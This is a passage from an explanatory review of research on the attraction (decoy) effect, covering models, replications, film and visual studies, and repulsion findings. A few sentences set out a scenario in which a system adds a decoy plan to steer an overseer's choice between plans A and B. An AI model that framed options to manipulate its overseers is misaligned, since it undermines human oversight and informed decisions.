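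- In the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator, people pay more attention to differences that are hard to tell apart. A and C are close together, so A's small advantages over C get extra weight.

Some evidence supports the general idea of paired comparisons. Eye-tracking work by Noguchi and Stewart suggests that people compare two options at a time on one attribute. Trendl also cites an experiment by Cataldo and Cohen, in which the attraction effect was stronger when the layout encouraged people to compare options attribute by attribute rather than consider each one as a whole.

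If comparisons cause the effect, changing their order should change the result. Evans, Holmes and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*. Fifty students saw three rectangles, one at a time for a second each, and tried to pick the largest. The target and the competitor had equal areas. The target's relative share was about 60% when the competitor came first and about 40% when the target did. When the decoy came first, the share was 56% if the target came next and 48% if the competitor did. The average over all orders was 51%.

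Order mattered, but not in the way the knockout suggests. The target's share was 62% when people saw the competitor, then the decoy, then the target, and 48% when they saw the decoy, then the competitor, then the target, although people in both groups could start by comparing the competitor with the decoy. Evans and colleagues also ran a second experiment with a decoy that was equally inferior to both core options, and order had almost the same effect. Most of the order effect must therefore come from something other than people noticing asymmetric dominance.

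Evans and colleagues explain it by forgetting. People remember the first rectangle less well, which weakens comparisons with it. When they added forgetting to the linear ballistic accumulator, the model fitted the choices better than the simpler rules they tried. Forgetting makes the model more realistic but also harder to prove wrong, because the model can now produce attraction or repulsion depending on the order. *Deviations of rational choice* similarly criticises the whole family of models for being complex and for often failing on other effects when tuned to one. Standard versions built to produce attraction don't by themselves explain the repulsion effects that later experiments found.

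### Learning from the menu

All these explanations treat C as a distraction, but it could also inform a traveller who has never visited the city and may not know what a central hotel costs. C's price suggests that such hotels can cost £165, which makes £140 for a better location look like good value. Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997) and Kamenica (2008) developed inference accounts of this kind, in which a sensible person with limited knowledge uses the menu to work out what is normal or what would suit them.

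The effect seems to persist even when the decoy gives people no new information about the other options, which suggests that learning from the decoy isn't the whole explanation. In Simonson and Tversky's microwave study, the worse deal seemed to make the similar oven more popular, although the students already knew about every oven. They also report an unpublished study by Payne, Bettman and Simonson, in which people chose among bets with stated outcomes and then played one for real money. Bets were on average 17% more popular when they dominated another available bet, although people can't learn anything about the prizes in a good bet from a bad one. People may still be using a habit of inference that works well elsewhere.

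Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a decoy could be useful even when every figure is on display, because people can't combine the figures precisely. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, summarise the argument. Suppose the traveller can rank the hotels on each attribute but has no idea how to add location and price together. With only A and B, each wins once, and the chance that A is better overall is a half. Three hotels can come in six orders of overall value, but A beats C on both attributes, so only three orders remain:

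- A, then C, then B
- A, then B, then C
- B, then A, then C.

A is better than B in two of the three possible orders. If these orders are equally likely, the chance that A is the better hotel rises from a half to two thirds. Choosing A is then the best decision for someone whose judgement of value is noisy.

The two-thirds figure assumes that the orders are equally likely, which may not be true. Suppose that the hotels' scores for location and cheapness are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and that a hotel's value is the sum of its two scores. A's lead over B in location is then the distance between the best and worst of three random numbers, while B's lead over A in cheapness is only the distance between the best and second best. A's lead is larger 80% of the time. Both calculations require C to come from the same pool as the other two, as it would if the traveller had picked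 three hotels at random.

On this account, the decoy should matter less when one option is obviously better, because even a noisy judgement will be correct. Farmer and colleagues tested this with gambles. In their first experiment, 47 people saw each gamble as two grids, with green squares showing the chance of winning and red squares showing the prize. One gamble might offer a 56% chance of 25 points, worth 14 on average, and another a 20% chance of 55 points, worth 11. The decoy had the same prize as the target but a lower chance of winning. Each gamble took a turn as the target, and the researchers subtracted the percentage of choices for the competitor from the percentage for the target.

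This difference was clearly above zero when the two main gambles had average values that were equal or 3 points apart, but it was not significant when they were 6 or 9 points apart. A second experiment with 143 students used gaps of 0%, 20%, 100% and 300%. When the gambles were written out in sentences, the effect fell steadily as the gap grew, to nearly zero at the largest gap. With grids it also shrank but did not disappear, and with rectangles it was small throughout and reversed slightly at the largest gap. Several of the significant results at larger gaps depended on leaving out people who chose the decoy unusually often.

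Decoys can therefore lead people to choose a gamble that is worth less on average, though participants lost nothing by it here because they received a flat fee or course credit. The shrinking effect is consistent with noise reduction, but other explanations predict it too. If a decoy multiplies the odds of choosing the target by 1.5, for whatever reason, a target's share rises ten points from 50% to 60%, but only three points from 90% to 93%.

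### When the author wants one answer

Under the inference accounts, the traveller's response can be rational, but only if C is on the menu for ordinary reasons. If C is an independent hotel that fills its rooms at £165, its price is evidence of what people will pay for that location. If A's owner lists C only to make A look cheap, £165 may be a price that nobody pays. The menu looks the same in both cases, and C may be available at £165 even in the second.

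The argument from rankings fails for the same reason. By Bayes' rule, seeing C should change the traveller's odds as follows:

odds that A is better, after seeing C = odds before × P(C is listed | A is better) / P(C is listed | B is better).

When hotels are put on the menu at random, a hotel that is worse than A on both attributes but not worse than B on both is more likely to appear if A is better than B. With three equally likely rankings, the odds that A is better rise from 1:1 to 2:1. But someone who wants to sell A can list a hotel like C whether or not A is better. Such a hotel is then certain to appear either way, so the odds should stay at 1:1.

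C could even be evidence against A. Suppose authors add a decoy 80% of the time when their favourite is the worse option and less likely to be chosen without one, but only 40% of the time when it is the better option. The ratio is then one half, and the chance that A is better falls to a third. A traveller who still treats C as a random hotel will think the chance is two thirds. The overseer choosing between plans A and B faces the same difficulty, because the system that added A′ could just as easily have added B′.

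An experimenter could separate the explanations by telling some participants that the third option, C, is there only to make A look good. Careful participants who had been learning from the menu should then ignore C. But the £40 gap would still be 62% of the price range, and A would still win three comparisons to B's two. If either of these facts is the real cause, the warning should make little difference.

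## Did the effect fail to replicate with realistic options?

In 2014, Frederick and colleagues reviewed dozens of attraction-effect experiments and found that nearly all had presented the options as a small grid of numbers, such as a price and a quality score for each of two beers. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with more realistic options, including the pen, paper towel and subscription studies, and could not reproduce any of the five. They concluded that the effect may occur only when numbers describe every attribute, and doubted that it mattered much in practice.

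Their article reports 38 studies. Half are new tests with realistic products, and the rest mostly compare numbers with pictures or repeat earlier experiments.

### Diluted drinks and bruised fruit

In each of the 19 new tests, Frederick and colleagues randomly assigned people to choose from either two options or the same two plus a decoy. People could see, taste or read a description of at least one attribute, without a number for it. The participants included students at universities in the United States and Singapore and picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration. The tests ranged in size from 68 to 681 people.

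In one test, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a fruit-flavoured drink, and 53% chose the grape. Another group tasted both drinks plus a half-strength grape. The diluted grape should have been a good decoy for the ordinary grape, but the share choosing ordinary grape fell to 39%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Adding diluted cherry instead barely changed the share choosing ordinary cherry, which went from 47% to 48%.

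The only clearly significant result among the 19 tests was also a fall in the target's share. Volvic spring water took 70% of choices against a brand called Penta, but 52% when the menu also included Duck Fart Spring Water, although only 2% chose that brand. Other decoys included a bruised apple, a view through a dirty window, a bad film sequel and jelly beans that tasted of dirt or earwax. The target's share rose in three tests, by at most five points, stayed level in two and fell in 14.

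Raw shares make the results look worse for the attraction effect than they were, because some decoys took choices from both of the other options. In a test with hotel rooms, the target's share fell from 70% to 67%, but 13% of people chose the decoy. The relative target share, which excludes those people, rose from 70% to 77%. Across all 19 tests, the relative share rose in six, fell in 12 and barely changed in one. On average, it fell by about three percentage points, compared with six for the raw share. The results still show no sign of attraction, though the tests are not all independent. In five pairs, including the two with Kool-Aid, the baseline shares add up to 100%, which suggests that both tests in the pair used the same baseline group.

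Frederick and colleagues suggest that a decoy's bad qualities can make the option it resembles less appealing. They cite a thought experiment from an economics textbook by David Kreps, in which thinking about mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing. They also suspect that repulsion is more common than attraction, except in highly abstract menus. One significant result in 19 is weak evidence for that, especially since it depends on a brand name chosen to be disgusting.

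### The same options as numbers and as pictures

A bottle of water differs from a beer with a quality score of 50 in many ways besides how it is presented, so the more informative studies kept the options the same and changed only how people learned about one attribute.

Two of these studies used gambles. In the first, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy, a 23% chance of $507, was worse than the riskier gamble in both probability and prize. Some people read the chances as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. The second study had 791 people and smaller prizes. Its decoy had the same 28% chance of winning as the target but paid $30 instead of $33.

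The table shows these results alongside those of two television studies, in which people saw either a rating or a photograph of each set's picture quality.

| Options | Format of one attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Decoy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | percentage | 14% | 28% | 2% |
| Gambles, large prizes | wheel | 24% | 26% | 0% |
| Gambles, small prizes | percentage | 21% | 37% | under 1% |
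| Gambles, small prizes | wheel | 34% | 35% | under 1% |
| Televisions, 240 people | rating | 33% | 57% | 2% |
| Televisions, 240 people | photograph | 53% | 35% | 2% |
| Televisions, 4,033 people | rating | 29% | 28% | 16% |
| Televisions, 4,033 people | photograph | 24% | 17% | 13% |

When the chances of winning were shown as percentages, the decoy doubled the target's share in the first gamble study and nearly doubled it in the second, but it had almost no effect when they were shown as wheels. In the pooled counts from both studies, a difference this large between the formats would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. People in a third study read the wheels fairly accurately, with estimates averaging 71% for the gamble with a 73% chance of winning and 28% for the one with a 28% chance.

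However, the wheels changed choices even without a decoy. The riskier gamble was 10 to 13 points more popular when its chances were shown on a wheel instead of as percentages. Adding a decoy to the percentage version raised the gamble's popularity to about the same level. Perhaps 28% of a circle looks like a better chance than the figure "28%", in which case the two formats did not offer quite the same choice. The results are also compatible with a small decoy effect with wheels. The pooled gain from adding a decoy was about one point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of six points to a gain of eight. The average gain in the 1982 experiment was nine points.

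In the first television study, the target cost $350 and the competitor cost $503. The decoy cost $11 less than the target, so the target did not strictly dominate it, but the decoy's picture was so much worse that the target was obviously the better deal. People saw picture quality either as photographs or as numerical ratings. To make the two formats comparable, Frederick and colleagues had 80 other people rate the photographs out of ten and used the averages (8.0, 5.5 and 3.5) as the ratings. The decoy helped the target when people saw ratings and seemed to hurt it when they saw photographs, though the second result was not quite significant.

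Frederick and colleagues then repeated the study with 4,033 people who had to answer a question before they could continue to a web page. Many seem to have clicked at random. Random clickers choose the target half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three, so its share falls even if the decoy influences nobody. To correct for this, the researchers assumed that everyone who chose the decoy had clicked at random, and that as many people had clicked at random on each of the other options. After they removed these answers, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 10% to 23% with ratings, so the attraction effect reappeared. With photographs, the share went from 8% to 7%, which did not reproduce the repulsion effect.

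The correction removes nearly half of the answers about televisions with ratings, and without it the target's share did not rise. Some people may also have wanted the decoy, which was the cheapest set.

If decoys work because options are described in numbers, they might also work when people first put their own numbers on what they see. In another television study, 1,945 people saw photographs and rated the picture quality, some before choosing and others afterwards. Among those who rated first, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%, a small but statistically significant gain. Among those who chose first, the share went from 34% to 37%, which could be chance. With the wheels, however, estimating the chances before choosing did not make the decoy work. The target's share was 29% without the decoy and 23% with it.

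Describing the options in words gave results similar to showing pictures. In a study where 275 picnickers chose between orange juices, a decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56% when people saw only a price and a quality score for each juice. When a description of the taste accompanied each score, the decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 26%. Another 517 picnickers saw prices and descriptions without scores. Adding the decoy lowered the target's share from 26% to 22% among those who only chose a juice, and from 21% to 19% among those who first scored the descriptions themselves.

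Replacing a number with a description can also change how good the product seems. The descriptions were meant to match quality scores of 70, 50 and 30, but only 10% of people scored all three juices within ten points of those numbers. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge that their first two television studies have the same weakness, since an average rating of 5.5 may not match a given viewer's opinion of the picture.

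Across all their studies, they found a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases where people saw only numbers, two of the five where pictures or descriptions accompanied the numbers, and none of the other 27. This contrast is hard to dismiss, although one of the four successes with only numbers depends on the correction for random clicking, and the five numbers-only cases don't include the large effect for orange juice with only prices and scores.

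Decoys have usually worked on menus that describe options in figures, such as the reliability and cost of the two plans described earlier. If the overseer instead read several pages about each plan or watched it being tried out, these results would give much less reason to expect an effect.

### Repeating the published studies

The subscription example was among the clearest failures. Frederick and colleagues showed 256 Boston picnickers the same offers that Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had shown their MBA students. Without the print-only decoy, 26% chose the combination of print and web access, compared with 23% when the decoy was included. When another 259 picnickers could also decline to subscribe, 14% chose the combination without the decoy and 15% chose it with the decoy. In a repeat with 2,003 web users, the figures were 25% and 21%.

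In the web version, 18% of people chose print alone, even though the combination cost the same. This suggests careless answering, which could hide an effect, but the effect is still absent when the people who chose print alone are left out. In both repeats that offered only subscriptions, about a quarter of the people who chose either web access or the combination took the combination, whether or not the print-only offer was there. In the original classroom, that share rose from 43% to 72% when the print-only offer was added. MBA students may read a price list more carefully than picnickers do, but if that explains the difference, the famous example would apply mainly to careful readers.

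The pen study also failed to replicate with 518 picnickers. When asked whether they would trade $6 for a Cross pen, 33% said they would without the worse pen among the options and 30% with it. When they were simply asked to choose between the money and a pen, the figures were 38% and 32%. The replication was not exact, because the choices were hypothetical, but the original result was statistically weak.

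Another repeat used written descriptions of Italian restaurants, following a 1998 study by Sankar Sen. The target had excellent food and rude waiters, the competitor had ordinary food and flawless service, and the decoy had worse food than the target and even worse service. Sen had reported that the decoy raised the target's share of choices from 38% to 61%, but only after excluding 18 people who chose the decoy. With about 200 people, Frederick and colleagues found that 47% chose the target without the decoy and 49% with it. A repeat of an experiment in which people picked the largest of three rectangles also failed to replicate the effect, although its layout differed from the original.

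The paper towel repeat is less clear. When Frederick and colleagues added a poor towel to a menu of two products, the good towel's share of choices went from 24% to 27%. The original study had instead swapped one decoy for another. By that comparison, the good towel's share was 27% beside the poor towel and 13% beside the poor tissues, a larger difference than the original 11 points. But the good tissues did no better beside their own decoy (66%) than beside the other (69%). Each of these groups had just over 50 people, too few to establish whether the effect is present or absent.

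Yang and Lynn (2014) had similar trouble. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, they reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product and 73 different menus with decoys. Only 11 produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than they expected given the studies' statistical power. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five successes, so the effect was probably present in some cases. But when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options, Yang and Lynn found the effect no more often than chance would predict.

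### Were these fair tests?

Huber, Payne and Puto, who had reported the effect in 1982, replied to both articles in 2014. They argued that five conditions can suppress the attraction effect and that many of the failed studies met at least one. Trendl lists the conditions:

- People already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor.
- They can't tell that the decoy is inferior.
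- Different people have different preferences between the target and the competitor.
- The decoy is undesirable.
- The decoy is too desirable.

Strong preferences could explain some of the failures. In the tests with realistic products, baseline splits were often lopsided, including 70 to 30 for both the hotels and the bottled water. But in 11 of the 19 tests, the target began with 40% to 60% of choices, and in those tests its relative share fell by less than one point on average.

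An even split can hide strong individual preferences. If half the tasters love cherry and half love grape, a decoy has almost nobody to sway. This is why the list includes differences between people as well as strong preferences, and choice totals alone can't rule those differences out. But with numerical options, the effect appeared even in gambles that split 86 to 14 and 79 to 21 before the decoy was added. Anyone who blames the hotel result on its 70 to 30 split has to explain why the effect appeared with these more uneven splits.

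Some decoys were too popular to be good examples of an inferior option. They took 13% of choices in the hotel test and in a test of milk and orange juice, and about 10% in three others. But in the five tests where no more than 2% chose the decoy, the target's raw share changed by +5, +1, 0, −3 and −18 points, so excluding the tests with popular decoys doesn't reveal an attraction effect.

Some of the decoys were also repellent. A mouldy orange or an earwax jelly bean could put people off all the options, and the spring water had a joke name. This objection doesn't apply to half-strength grape Kool-Aid or to a gamble with a slightly smaller prize. It also leaves only a narrow range of suitable decoys, because a decoy has to be bad enough that almost nobody wants it but not so bad that it makes the similar option less appealing.

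The wheel studies are the hardest to explain away. In the first two studies, only one of the 324 people who saw the decoy gamble with wheels chose it, so they evidently recognised that it was worse than at least one other option. The same decoys had produced the attraction effect when people read percentages instead.

In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* (2014), Simonson argued more broadly that other influences on a choice, such as what people value, usually matter more than asymmetric dominance. He therefore found it unsurprising that the effect disappears when those influences are strong or when people are unlikely to perceive the dominance. He thought Frederick and colleagues should have repeated the original studies more accurately and investigated what makes people notice dominance. He also thought most of the Yang and Lynn studies had not properly tested the effect.

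The complaint about accuracy is fair for the pen study, which used hypothetical choices, and for the rectangles. But Simonson also maintained that the effect often appears when price is one of the attributes, and several failures don't fit this claim easily. A price may help people compare options, but it wasn't enough to produce the effect with the hotel rooms, the televisions with photographs, the orange juice with verbal descriptions or the magazine subscriptions.

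Both sides agree that decoys often do nothing, but they disagree about what that implies. The effect's defenders argue that a failed test may show only that the conditions were wrong. Frederick and colleagues doubt that an effect requiring such restrictive conditions matters outside the laboratory. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) gives that doubt some support, as it reports a later field experiment that found no sign of the effect on a large flight comparison website. The defenders' position is also difficult to test if they identify the unsuitable conditions only after an experiment has failed. A fair test would measure people's preferences first, then choose the target, competitor and decoy to suit each person.

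### Films chosen to suit each viewer

Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, tried to address the objections before running the test. They used film posters because most people know many films and have opinions about them, and posters have no attribute scores to compare.

In the first experiment, people rated 200 popular films from 1 to 7 and reported which ones they had seen. A few days later, they chose from menus that the researchers had built from their individual ratings. The target and the competitor had the same rating, at least 4, and the decoy's rating was at least three points lower. The person had seen either all of the films in a menu or none of them, to keep familiarity from influencing the choice.

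Suppose a viewer rates *Interstellar* and *Love Actually* 6 each, but rates *Gravity*, another space film, only 3. *Gravity* can then act as a decoy for *Interstellar*, and another romantic comedy that the viewer rates 2 can act as a decoy for *Love Actually*. The viewer sees the two favourites once with each decoy. If decoys work, viewers should choose each favourite more often when it appears with its own decoy. Each favourite is the target once, when its own decoy is shown, so the target's average share should be 50% if decoys do nothing.

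Finding films that viewers would regard as similar was the difficult part. The researchers used software that compared the words in plot summaries, cast lists and other descriptions of more than 9,000 films, then combined the results with genre labels. The software recognised themes well but sometimes missed what mattered to a viewer. For example, it matched *Interstellar* with *WALL·E*, a children's animation also set in space. The genre labels had the opposite problem and failed to connect two Monty Python films because one was listed only as a comedy.

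After exclusions for careless ratings, 101 people made an average of 14 choices each. They chose the target 50% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 52%. This null result is less clear than it looks because viewers gave low similarity ratings to many of the target and decoy pairs the researchers asked about. The researchers had mostly asked about the pairs they trusted least, so the other pairs may have seemed more alike. Still, Trendl concluded that a significant proportion of the menus had probably failed to create the right situation, in which viewers connect the worse film with the target.

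The second experiment started with 400 films and used a website with 156 genre categories instead of 18. The researchers assembled 1,242 candidate pairs and had 60 people judge their similarity, with ten judgements for each pair. They kept the 253 pairs that averaged at least 4.5 out of 7. The matching by personal ratings was the same, but after choosing, viewers also rated the similarity of the films on their own menus. This time most agreed that the target and the decoy were alike and that the target and the competitor were not.

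The result barely changed. In this experiment, 135 people made an average of 16 choices each. Excluding the 4.3% of trials in which they chose the decoy, they chose the target 50% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 51%. If the decoys had helped their targets as much as the average decoy did in 1982, the figure would have been about 59%. The effect did not appear among the best-matched films either. For a menu where the target and the decoy seemed as similar as possible and the target and the competitor as different as possible, a statistical model predicted a target share of 41%, with a wide interval from 31% to 52%. The researchers registered their design and analysis before collecting any choices, so they could not have picked a favourable analysis afterwards.

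This is a better test than the Kool-Aid or bottled water studies, but the viewers may not have been nearly indifferent between the films. Someone can give two films the same score out of seven and still prefer one. A target share of 50% doesn't show indifference either, because a viewer who always chooses *Interstellar* over *Love Actually* picks the target on one menu and the competitor on the other, which averages to 50%.

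The spread of results suggests that many viewers usually picked the same favourite on both menus. Each person made so few choices that picking between the two favourites at random would have given individual target shares a standard deviation of at least 12 percentage points, but the actual figure was 7. Viewers may have preferred the same favourite all along, or remembered choosing it earlier in the session, a problem similar to the one Huber and colleagues had when they tested the same students twice.

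A decoy changes fewer choices when viewers already choose consistently. The observed spread is roughly what we would expect if viewers picked one favourite about 92% of the time. In that case, a decoy that multiplies the odds of choosing its target by 1.5, as in the earlier example, would raise the average target share only to about 53%. The experiment rules out even an effect of that size, but by the same rough calculation, it can't rule out an effect of three or four percentage points on undecided viewers.

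The decoys were also a little unusual. The target and the competitor had the same rating, so a decoy rated three points below the target was also three points below the competitor. Rath and colleagues would expect a proper decoy to lose to the target but be chosen about half the time against the competitor, whereas these films would presumably have lost to both. Only their resemblance to the target linked them to it. A decoy described by numbers can also be worth less than both core options, but people can at least see an attribute on which it beats the competitor. *Gravity* has no obvious advantage over *Love Actually* for someone who rates it three points lower.

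The experiment also didn't include a version with numbers, such as the same films with scores for acting and story, so it can't show whether the posters removed the effect or a decoy would have failed with these choices in any format. Trendl doubts that the effect requires numbers, because other researchers have found it with the lengths of lines, the shapes of circles and planned movements. Rath and Marupudi revisit this question in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*. *Interstellar* and *Love Actually* differ mainly in kind, while two bottles of different sizes differ in amount, and *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* treats these as separate types of visual attribute. A null result with films may therefore reveal little about choices where people can see how much better one option is than another.

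## When does a decoy attract, do nothing or repel?

In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) tested whether a decoy has a different effect when options differ in amount than when they differ in kind. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, so a half-empty bottle might make a full one look fuller or better value. Colours such as red and green have no such scale, so a decoy has no perceived amount to shift.

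### Amounts and kinds

In the first experiment, about 1,500 people looked at photographs of olive oil bottles and imagined buying one. Larger bottles cost more, but a partly filled bottle cost as much as a full one of the same size. People chose between a full large bottle and a full small one, with or without a decoy, which was a partly filled bottle of either size. The large decoy raised the full large bottle's share from 43% to 70%, and the small decoy raised the full small bottle's share from 57% to 80%. These figures exclude 24 people who chose a decoy. Even if all 24 had seen the same decoy, the full bottle of that size would have gained at least 18 points in its share of all choices, so regularity clearly failed.

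The effect persisted when Brendl and colleagues added price tags, moved the decoy to the edge of the display, or placed the competitor between the decoy and the target. It also appeared when the options differed in other amounts, but it reversed when they differed in kind.

| Options | What people could see | Comparison | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large oil bottle | bottle size, amount of oil | no decoy, then decoy | 43% → 70% |
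| Small oil bottle | bottle size, amount of oil | no decoy, then decoy | 57% → 80% |
| Seats at a debate | distance from each speaker | competitor's decoy, then target's | 40% → 58% |
| Gambling tables | size of winning area, share of table it covers | competitor's decoy, then target's | 32% → 42% |
| Photo prints | size, sharpness | competitor's decoy, then target's | 28% → 57% |
| Scarves | pattern, colour | no decoy, then decoy | 65% → 55% |
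| Logos | typeface, letter spacing | no decoy, then decoy | 55% → 46% |
| Arrow signs | colours, shape | no decoy, then decoy | 40% → 32% |

The scarf result is the weakest of the three reversals. Many people liked the supposed decoy, so the researchers dropped everyone who preferred it to the target or couldn't decide between them, which removed nearly half of the attentive participants. The logo and sign results are more convincing. One decoy had unevenly spaced letters and the other had a distorted arrow, and at most 1.5% of people chose them. The competitor's raw share rose from 45% to 53% with the logos and from 60% to 68% with the signs, so these repulsion effects violate regularity.

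Brendl and colleagues suggest that people see two options of the same colour or typeface as members of one category, so a fault in one counts against the other. This resembles the earlier idea that thinking about bad French food makes good French food less appealing.

However, no two of these experiments used the same product and differed only in the type of attribute. The decoys in the first group offered less of something good, while the logo and sign decoys had a visible defect. A defect, unlike a half-empty bottle, may put people off similar options whether or not the options differ in amount.

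The earlier gambles shown as wheels also fit this explanation poorly, because a shaded slice of a circle is a visible amount, yet the decoys had almost no effect. The gambling tables in the newer experiment also showed chances as areas, and the decoys worked. One possible reason for the difference is that the newer decoys were much worse than their targets. The large decoy offered a 34% chance of $32.50 against the target's 48% chance of $50, while one wheel decoy differed from its target only in its slightly smaller prize. Brendl and colleagues themselves say that visible amounts are neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

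### Charts, tables and the order of the options

Charts show numerical information without numerals, so they help to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the numerals. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2016), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, presented options as points on a scatterplot. They found good evidence of attraction in experiments with gyms and bets, but a related experiment on two visualisation datasets was inconclusive. Scatterplots may suit decoys well, because an option that is better on both axes sits visibly above and to one side of the option it beats.

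Other charts may work differently. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared a table with four kinds of chart, using magazine subscriptions, video streaming, coffee gift cards and phone plans. Two kinds of bar chart reduced the decoy effect.

The layout could matter too. In Cataldo and Cohen's 2019 experiment, which showed the attributes as bars, the attraction effect appeared when each option had its own row and disappeared when each had its own column.

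A much larger experiment did not confirm this difference. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people to choose among consumer goods such as paper towels, highlighters and walking shoes. The 24 conditions combined two layouts, two formats (numbers or bars) and all six orders of target, competitor and decoy. The researchers planned for about 900 choices per condition, enough to detect a relative target share of 58%. Attraction was robust across the conditions, and its strength depended on the format and the order but not on the layout.

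Hasan and colleagues also reanalysed a later set of experiments by Cataldo and Cohen. With bars, the effect again depended on the layout. With numbers, two experiments showed no overall effect and a third showed weak attraction. They also mention a study by Liu and Trueblood, which used tables of numbers for choices between tasks of varying difficulty and length and found weak repulsion. So the use of numbers or bars doesn't by itself determine whether a decoy attracts.

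The order of the options has had more consistent effects, although these depend on the task. Evans and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw three rectangles in a row and picked the largest. Averaged over all six orders, there was a small attraction effect. Three orders produced strong attraction, one produced little or no effect, and the two with the competitor between the target and the decoy produced strong repulsion. Separating the target and decoy in this way did not reverse the effect with the olive oil bottles, so a rule about where to put a decoy when people judge size may not apply when they choose what they would like to buy.

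### Repulsion when money is at stake

In 2018, Spektor and two other researchers found repulsion when people judged rectangles arranged in a triangle instead of a row. To test whether this was specific to judging shapes, Spektor and colleagues designed a later experiment in which people saw the same shapes but sometimes chose between amounts of money.

Each option consisted of a horizontal and a vertical bar, both partly full. In one of two sessions, held at least a week apart, 55 people tried to pick the option whose bars were fullest in total. In the other, each option was a lottery that paid the amount shown by one of its two bars, with equal chances. A full bar was worth €2. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible on average should have made the same choices in both sessions.

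The researchers had predicted repulsion for the visual task and attraction for the lotteries, but they found repulsion in both. The relative target share was 48.1% in the visual task (95% interval 47.4% to 48.7%) and 48.7% with the lotteries (47.5% to 49.8%). Both shares are only slightly below 50%, but 700 trials per session made the difference measurable.

The researchers also tracked eye movements. People looked more often between the two bars of one option than between matching bars of different options, so they mostly seemed to assess each option as a whole. The more often they compared matching bars, the more likely they were to choose the target, which weakened the repulsion. Noguchi and Stewart's eye-tracking study had found an attraction effect, and people in that study more often compared options on a single attribute. Neither pattern proves that the comparisons cause the choice,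 because someone already inclined towards the target might move their eyes differently.

It is less clear that people rejected the target because the decoy was inferior. If they confused the two, the target would lose choices through the similarity effect. Spektor and colleagues argue against this using their easiest trials, where people chose the decoy only 2.4% of the time and still slightly favoured the competitor. They also calculated that, for confusion alone to explain the results, people would have to treat the target and decoy as equals about half the time in the hardest trials and about a tenth of the time in the easiest. They consider this implausible, but a drop of that size seems natural if larger differences make options easier to tell apart.

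The experiment also had no menus with only two options, so it can't show that a decoy raised the competitor's share above what it would have been without one. On the easiest trials, swapping one decoy for the other changed an option's share by about two points, no more than the share the decoys took. The logos and arrow signs are therefore stronger evidence of repulsion than the bars, even though the bars involved real money.

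### Does the decoy lose to both options?

Rath and colleagues offer a different explanation for the conflicting results with shapes. They argue that people could see that many of the decoys were worse than the competitor as well as the target, so people did not perceive those decoys as asymmetrically dominated.

The money bars have the same problem as rectangles judged by area, because anyone who adds up each option's two bars will find the decoy worse than both other options.

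Rath and colleagues tested their explanation in four experiments with rectangles and a new set of star-like shapes. People had to find the largest rectangle, or the star that needed the least extra sand to fill it out into a square. It is harder to work out the sand needed from a star's width and the depth of its notches than to work out a rectangle's area from its width and height.

1. In the first experiment, 61 people compared the decoy with either the target or the competitor. They were more accurate when comparing it with the target, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. The stars therefore had the stronger asymmetry.
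2. In the second, 42 people chose among three stars arranged in a triangle. The relative target share was 53.7%, a clear attraction effect in the arrangement that had earlier produced repulsion.
3. In the third, 68 people chose among three rectangles in the same arrangement. The share was 50.0%, with no sign of attraction or repulsion.
4. In the fourth, 42 people compared pairs of rectangles placed side by side or diagonally, and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7. Comparing the decoy with the target was easier than comparing it with the competitor, by 0.7 points side by side and 0.4 diagonally. But people correctly rejected the decoy 87% of the time against the target and 85% against the competitor.

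The last two figures support the main claim. On the definition that Rath and colleagues prefer, the competitor should beat the decoy only about half the time, but with these rectangles it won far more often, so the lack of attraction is unsurprising. The comparison with stars is less decisive, because the two sets of shapes were used in different tasks, and different people made the paired and three-way choices. Nobody has shown from these data that the people who saw the strongest asymmetry were the ones the decoy swayed.

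Rath and Marupudi ran a cleaner test with fractions, which let them vary how hard a comparison is without changing the format. Comparing 12/35 with 9/35 is easy, but comparing 9/35 with 17/71 takes some work. In their experiment, 55 people chose among three fractions at a time. The decoy was always easy to compare with the target. When it was also easy to compare with the competitor, the relative target share was 50.7%, and the difference from 50% could be chance. When that comparison was hard, the share was 54.5%. The same people did both versions, and the difference between the two shares was statistically significant.

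Attraction also occurred with a mixture of pictures and numbers. Thirty people saw three discs of metal with a price printed on each and tried to choose the lowest price per unit of area. The relative target share was 59%. Printing a number on a picture therefore doesn't stop a decoy from working, as long as people find it hard to combine the two.

These results suggest that a decoy attracts when it is easy to compare with the target and hard to compare with the competitor. In the two-plan example, A′ should therefore have little effect on an overseer who has already set a dollar value for each point of reliability, because that overseer can easily compare A′ with B as well.

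The explanation accounts less well for repulsion. Rath and colleagues expect a decoy without asymmetry to do nothing, so they reanalysed the data from the money bars. Their best-fitting model showed no reliable effect of which option was the target. They suggest that the original result came from averaging over several features that varied between trials. But Spektor and colleagues had balanced those features across the choices of target, so averaging alone should not have produced repulsion.

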